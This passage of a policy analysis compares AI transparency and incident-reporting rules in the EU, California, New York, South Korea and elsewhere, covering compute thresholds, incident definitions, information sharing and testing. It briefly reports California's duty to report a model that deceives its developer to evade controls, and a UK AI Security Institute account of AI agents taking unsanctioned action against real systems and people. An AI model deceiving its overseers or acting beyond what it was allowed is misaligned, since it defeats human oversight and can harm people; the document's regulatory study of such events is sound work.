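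Meta has agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme with Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO, according to the regulator's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). The ICO wants to examine the technology and users' feedback as the product develops. A regulator in another country would have to negotiate its own scheme or persuade the ICO to share what it learns.

Meta may be able to choose how much it documents in the EU, too. In October, it had not said whether it would publish the weights of its new Muse Wonder model, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that this decision would determine how Meta files the model in Europe, since the AI Act exempts some open-source models from documentation duties. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, though, and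 Muse Wonder may be one, since Meta says it matches ChatGPT and Claude.

### When one report is cheaper than five

Meta can afford to write separate documentation for each market more easily than a start-up can. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* argues that small companies can't afford the legal and technical staff needed to satisfy conflicting rules. Some may prefer a single set of documents, while others may stay out of the strictest markets.

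Regulators can also change the cost of complying in several markets, as Christoph argued in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (2026). A developer writing its first safety report for the AI Office can write it for Europe alone or make it usable by other regulators. Christoph recommended that the AI Office require a standard summary stating which version of the model the evaluators tested, how much access they had, what methods and statistical tests they used, and which hazards they looked for. A regulator in Tokyo could then decide whether those tests were good enough without ordering new ones. If every regulator designs its own template, the developer might have to write a separate report for each.

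By April, Christoph was warning about the effects of the delay. Without detailed guidance, companies write their own interim documents, which turn into separate systems for each country and become expensive to merge. So companies may end up with regional documentation because nobody agreed on a format in time, even if most of them would have preferred a single report.

### Which duties will probably spread

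| Duty | Will companies follow it worldwide? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training data | Probably | The developer trains one model for every market |
| Tests for serious risks | Probably | The results apply wherever the company sells the model |
| Public safety framework | In effect, yes | One web page can satisfy several laws, and anyone can read it |
| Hidden marks in AI output | Probably, in a basic form | Files cross borders, and the developer can't tell where they will end up |
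| Public summary of training data | Partly | Anyone can read it, but local law determines what it covers |
| Visible labels and chatbot notices | Sometimes | An app can show them only in certain countries, but showing them to everyone may be simpler |
| Documentation for business customers | Only for customers that need it | The developer can send a file to one customer and not another |
| Reports to a regulator | No | Only the authority that is owed the report receives it |
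| Explanations of individual decisions | No | A local bank, employer or public office has to write each one |

The entry on hidden marks is among the less certain ones. OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) backs the EU's labelling code and presents this as continuing years of work on provenance, meaning information about where a file came from. A company that already marks its output has little reason to do so only in Europe. But it probably wouldn't use the Chinese version everywhere, since that requires a provider's name or code and a content number in each file. The mark companies use across markets is therefore likely to be the simplest one that several laws accept.

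A developer might test a model thoroughly but publish the results only where a law requires it. People elsewhere would benefit from any fixes but couldn't check whether the developer had made them.

The duty to explain individual decisions is the least likely to spread, though these explanations matter more to most people than a developer's safety framework. Siegmann and Anderljung expected EU rules to influence large American companies in other areas, but did not expect them to spread through credit scoring or government uses of AI. A model developer that follows the AI Act everywhere can give a Kenyan bank better information about its model, but only Kenyan law can make the bank tell customers why it refused them a loan.

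## Which differences obstruct cooperation between governments

Kenya's regulators have little reason to care how Portuguese lenders explain loan refusals, but they have more reason to care if a model that Kenyan banks rely on starts behaving dangerously in Portugal. To handle such problems together, governments need to monitor the same models, receive comparable incident reports, be allowed to share them, and trust one another's tests. Existing law falls short on all four, but some of the gaps obstruct cooperation much more than others.

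### Which models the rules cover

Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 calculations, five times the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and sells it in the EU, California, New York and South Korea. The company must notify the European Commission and report serious incidents to the AI Office. It can try to persuade the Commission that the model is an exception.

The other three governments have no right to any of this because the rules on the most capable models in California, New York and South Korea start at 10^26 calculations, twice as many. The company could still tell California about an incident voluntarily, as Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*.

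California also counts the calculations a company uses to change a model later. If the company used another 6 × 10^25 calculations to improve its model, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and California's rules would start to apply, perhaps a year after the EU's.

Most models in the EU's class are in this position. By May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking about fifteen models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 calculations and three trained with more, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. The true numbers are probably higher, because Epoch can count only models whose training calculations it can estimate.

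*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the computing power used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a leading developer would reach California's threshold about twenty months after reaching the EU's, though a smaller company might never reach it.

The EU could match California's scope by raising its threshold to 10^26, as some researchers recommend, but the AI Office would then lose its automatic claim to information about some fifteen models unless it singled them out individually. The shared threshold might also be a poor guide to danger. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training. One is to give a model more computing power while it works out an answer, which the thresholds don't count. Regulators also depend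 on the developers' own figures.

### What counts as an incident

Even if a model is large enough to fall under both EU and California rules, the incident reports required in each place would not match. In the EU, a "serious incident" is one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. California's "critical safety incident" mostly concerns disasters. It includes harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It also includes theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or is injured.

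In California, one category of reportable incident doesn't require harm. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

The table shows what a developer that has signed the EU's code of practice would have to report for a model covered by both sets of rules.

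| Event | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the weights and nobody is hurt | Within 5 days | No duty |
| The model deceives its developer and raises catastrophic risk, but does no harm | No incident report | Within 15 days |
| The model contributes to one person's death, without theft or loss of control | Within 10 days | No duty |
| The model contributes to a breach of EU fundamental-rights law | Within 15 days | No duty |
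| The model causes serious and irreversible disruption to a power grid | Within 2 days | Only if the damage reaches the catastrophic level or someone is hurt through loss of control |

The theft of weights is the most worrying case. A developer that notices the theft is unlikely to see what the thieves do with the model, so a rule that requires a report only after an injury may bring the report too late for other governments to prepare. California's legislature chose this rule deliberately. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists amendments that limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

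The EU's requirement to report theft of model weights is less certain than the table suggests. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for AI systems and never adapted it when they added rules on models. Stolen weights are not obviously a malfunctioning system. The five-day deadline comes from the voluntary code, so a developer that hasn't signed it, such as Meta, could argue that it has nothing to report until the theft causes harm.

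The entry on fundamental rights is also hard to use abroad, because an official in Seoul can't apply a category that depends on EU law. Gomez and colleagues expect even developers to struggle to apply it under time pressure.

Gomez and colleagues wrote eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response and tried them on ten documented incidents. This was a desk exercise, so it shows what the laws would catch, not what companies have reported. It also found weaknesses that the EU and California share. Both assess incidents one at a time, so a manipulation campaign made up of thousands of minor events might never trigger a report, and neither has a separate channel for near misses. Some campaigns would escape any reporting duty on developers. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors found the Russian-linked Pravda and Doppelgänger operations, which left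 no signal in any developer's systems.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) separates the definition of an incident from the categories that databases use to sort incidents. Governments have to reconcile conflicting definitions, because a definition determines a legal duty. Several sorting schemes can coexist, since one database can label the same event by its cause and by the harm it did.

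New York's RAISE Act also shows that copying a definition can solve the problem. It ended up with California's, so the two states should receive comparable reports, although New York requires them within 72 hours. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* notes that Chinese rules, like the American state laws, require companies to report serious incidents quickly. But it lists theft of weights among the incidents that California's law covers without mentioning that someone must be hurt. Two governments that agreed in such general terms could easily expect different reports.

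Many governments would receive no report at all. Schwab and colleagues found some provision on reporting in ten of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, so *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) goes too far in claiming that nobody outside the EU and California requires or even encourages AI-specific reports. But only three of the provisions Schwab and colleagues found set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it.

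### Permission to pass a report on

Differences in scope would matter less if governments could tell each other about the incidents they learn of. The EU would learn about the theft of weights, California would learn about the deceptive model, and each could inform the other.

Secrecy rules limit what governments can share with each other. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with a foreign regulator only under an agreement that guarantees enough confidentiality. California's SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services send incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign regulators. The Office must also produce an annual report, but its data is anonymised and aggregated, so EU regulators couldn't tell from it whether an incident involved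 a model sold in Europe.

American states cannot make treaties, but they can make looser arrangements with foreign governments. California linked its carbon market to Québec's, and in 2020 a federal court rejected the Trump administration's attempt to end the link. A similar arrangement for incident reports seems possible if the EU's AI Office is willing to deal with a state.

The federal government would be a more natural partner than California. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to test their models before release, so it may know more about those models. But the companies take part voluntarily, and national security concerns can limit cooperation. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the government blocked people who were not US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Under an order like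 that, most foreign institutes couldn't test the models, whatever the transparency laws required.

Information can flow more easily to a strong regulator than from it. Schwab and colleagues discuss a proposal for a country such as Kenya to keep its own database of serious incidents, sorted by the EU code's harm categories, and share it with the AI Office. The Office can demand information from a developer or order it to restrict a model, which Kenya probably can't do. But the Office, as the better-resourced partner, would set the agenda, and Kenya might learn little in return.

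Publication avoids the secrecy problem. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. Neither EU nor Californian law would clearly have required a report unless an event caused one of the listed harms. Because the Institute published its account, every government could read it on the same day.

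### Whether one country's tests count in another

A regulator that receives a foreign safety report has to decide whether to believe it. The EU's code requires signatories to use outside evaluators, except where a model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find suitable experts. California and New York only ask developers to say whether they used any. Illinois's SB 315, approved in 2026, requires outside evaluation. A report that satisfies California could therefore rest entirely on the company's own tests, and the AI Office might reasonably ask for new tests. The standard summary that Christoph proposed would at least make that difference visible.

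Countries sometimes deal with differences between their rules through mutual recognition, in which each accepts checks made under the other's rules. The AI Act allows this for inspection bodies in countries that have an agreement with the EU. That provision is of limited use here because companies check most high-risk systems in sensitive areas themselves, and it doesn't cover evaluations of general-purpose models. SB 53 lets California accept an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own, but not a foreign one.

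Common technical standards need less diplomacy because two regulators could accept the same test method without changing their laws. But following a standard gives a company a legal benefit under the AI Act only if the Commission has officially listed that standard, and the European standards are late.

Cooperation has gone further among the institutes that test models. Ten members, including the EU, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the United States, formed an international network in 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members have run joint tests to see whether they get the same results from the same model. This trust doesn't depend on any statute, but it is limited by what the institutes can do after a bad result. Schwab and colleagues counted eleven jurisdictions with an evaluation body, and only the European AI Office had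 the power to act on what it found.

### What the international agreements add

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires states that ratify it to provide for transparency suited to the context, documentation that lets people challenge decisions, and notices telling people they are dealing with a machine. Each state can choose how to cover private companies, so two countries could both comply without having to give each other comparable information. The treaty also sets no compute threshold and no common form for reporting incidents.

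The Council of Europe's AI convention has uneven reach. Eleven states from outside the Council helped negotiate it, of which five were Latin American and most of the others were rich OECD members. No African country took part, nor did China or India. Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers in 2025, after the text was final.

The G7's Hiroshima process includes a reporting framework that the OECD has run since 2025. Companies answer the same questions about how they manage the risks of advanced AI, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations had taken part when the OECD first analysed the results that year. The framework gives every government the same document in the same format, which no statute does. But companies choose whether to answer and how much to say, and nobody checks the answers against internal records.

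The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* also sets out a separate form for incidents, with 29 criteria that countries can adapt to their own law. If California and the EU both used the form, their reports would at least be comparable where they overlapped. The form wouldn't help with the stolen weights in California, because it doesn't create a duty to report where the law has none. Gomez and Machado conclude in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that spotting patterns across several developers would take shared definitions, compatible formats and data-sharing agreements together.

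The *International AI Safety Report* can give governments with incompatible laws a shared account of the evidence. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China and the EU, nominated experts to advise on it. However, the report makes no policy recommendations and can't cover incidents as recent as last week.

### Whether federal law has replaced the American state laws

A foreign government might reasonably wait to see whether California's rules survive, though so far they have. Congress dropped a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025. That December, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some federal funding, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move to override state AI laws since that month, according to Broadband Breakfast's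 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives drafted a bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast November's midterm elections, but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard and closer ties with Europe.

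A federal law that replaced state rules would give the AI Office one American partner instead of several, but whether that helped would depend on what the new law required. If Congress removed California's duty to publish safety frameworks and put nothing in its place, regulators abroad would have less published information to review.

### The case for leaving differences alone

Nobody yet knows which transparency rules work, which is a good reason to let them differ. CSIS describes American states as test beds. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the later state bills that CSIS compared includes this requirement. Giardini and colleagues suggest that a government writing an information right could take its list of required contents from Brazil, its procedure from South Korea and its exceptions from the EU.

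Treating different laws as experiments teaches little unless somebody measures the results. CSIS mostly shows which proposals became law, and those were close to what the industry already practised. Lawmakers may drop a duty because companies oppose it, not because it failed. The experiments are also not fully independent. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then led work on the EU's code, and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the EU's code and the report that preceded SB 53. CSIS thinks that such overlaps, along with lobbying by the same few companies, explain the similarities better than the Brussels Effect does.

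Differences between the rules can still help cooperation. The EU's lower compute threshold covers models that California's rules leave out, and California's deception rule covers behaviour that the EU's definition misses. Together they cover more than two identical sets of rules would, provided the regulators can tell each other what they find. Limits on sharing information are therefore more harmful than the difference between the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds.

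The case for letting countries set different rules is strongest for explanation duties. If Austria requires a fuller explanation of a refused loan than Brazil does, the Brazilian borrower may be worse off, but regulators in each country can do their jobs without the other's letters. Cooperation matters when one company sells the same scoring or hiring program in both countries and officials suspect that it discriminates. They would then want the program's documentation and its results for different groups, which a letter to one rejected applicant wouldn't contain even if both countries had copied Article 86 of the EU AI Act word for word.
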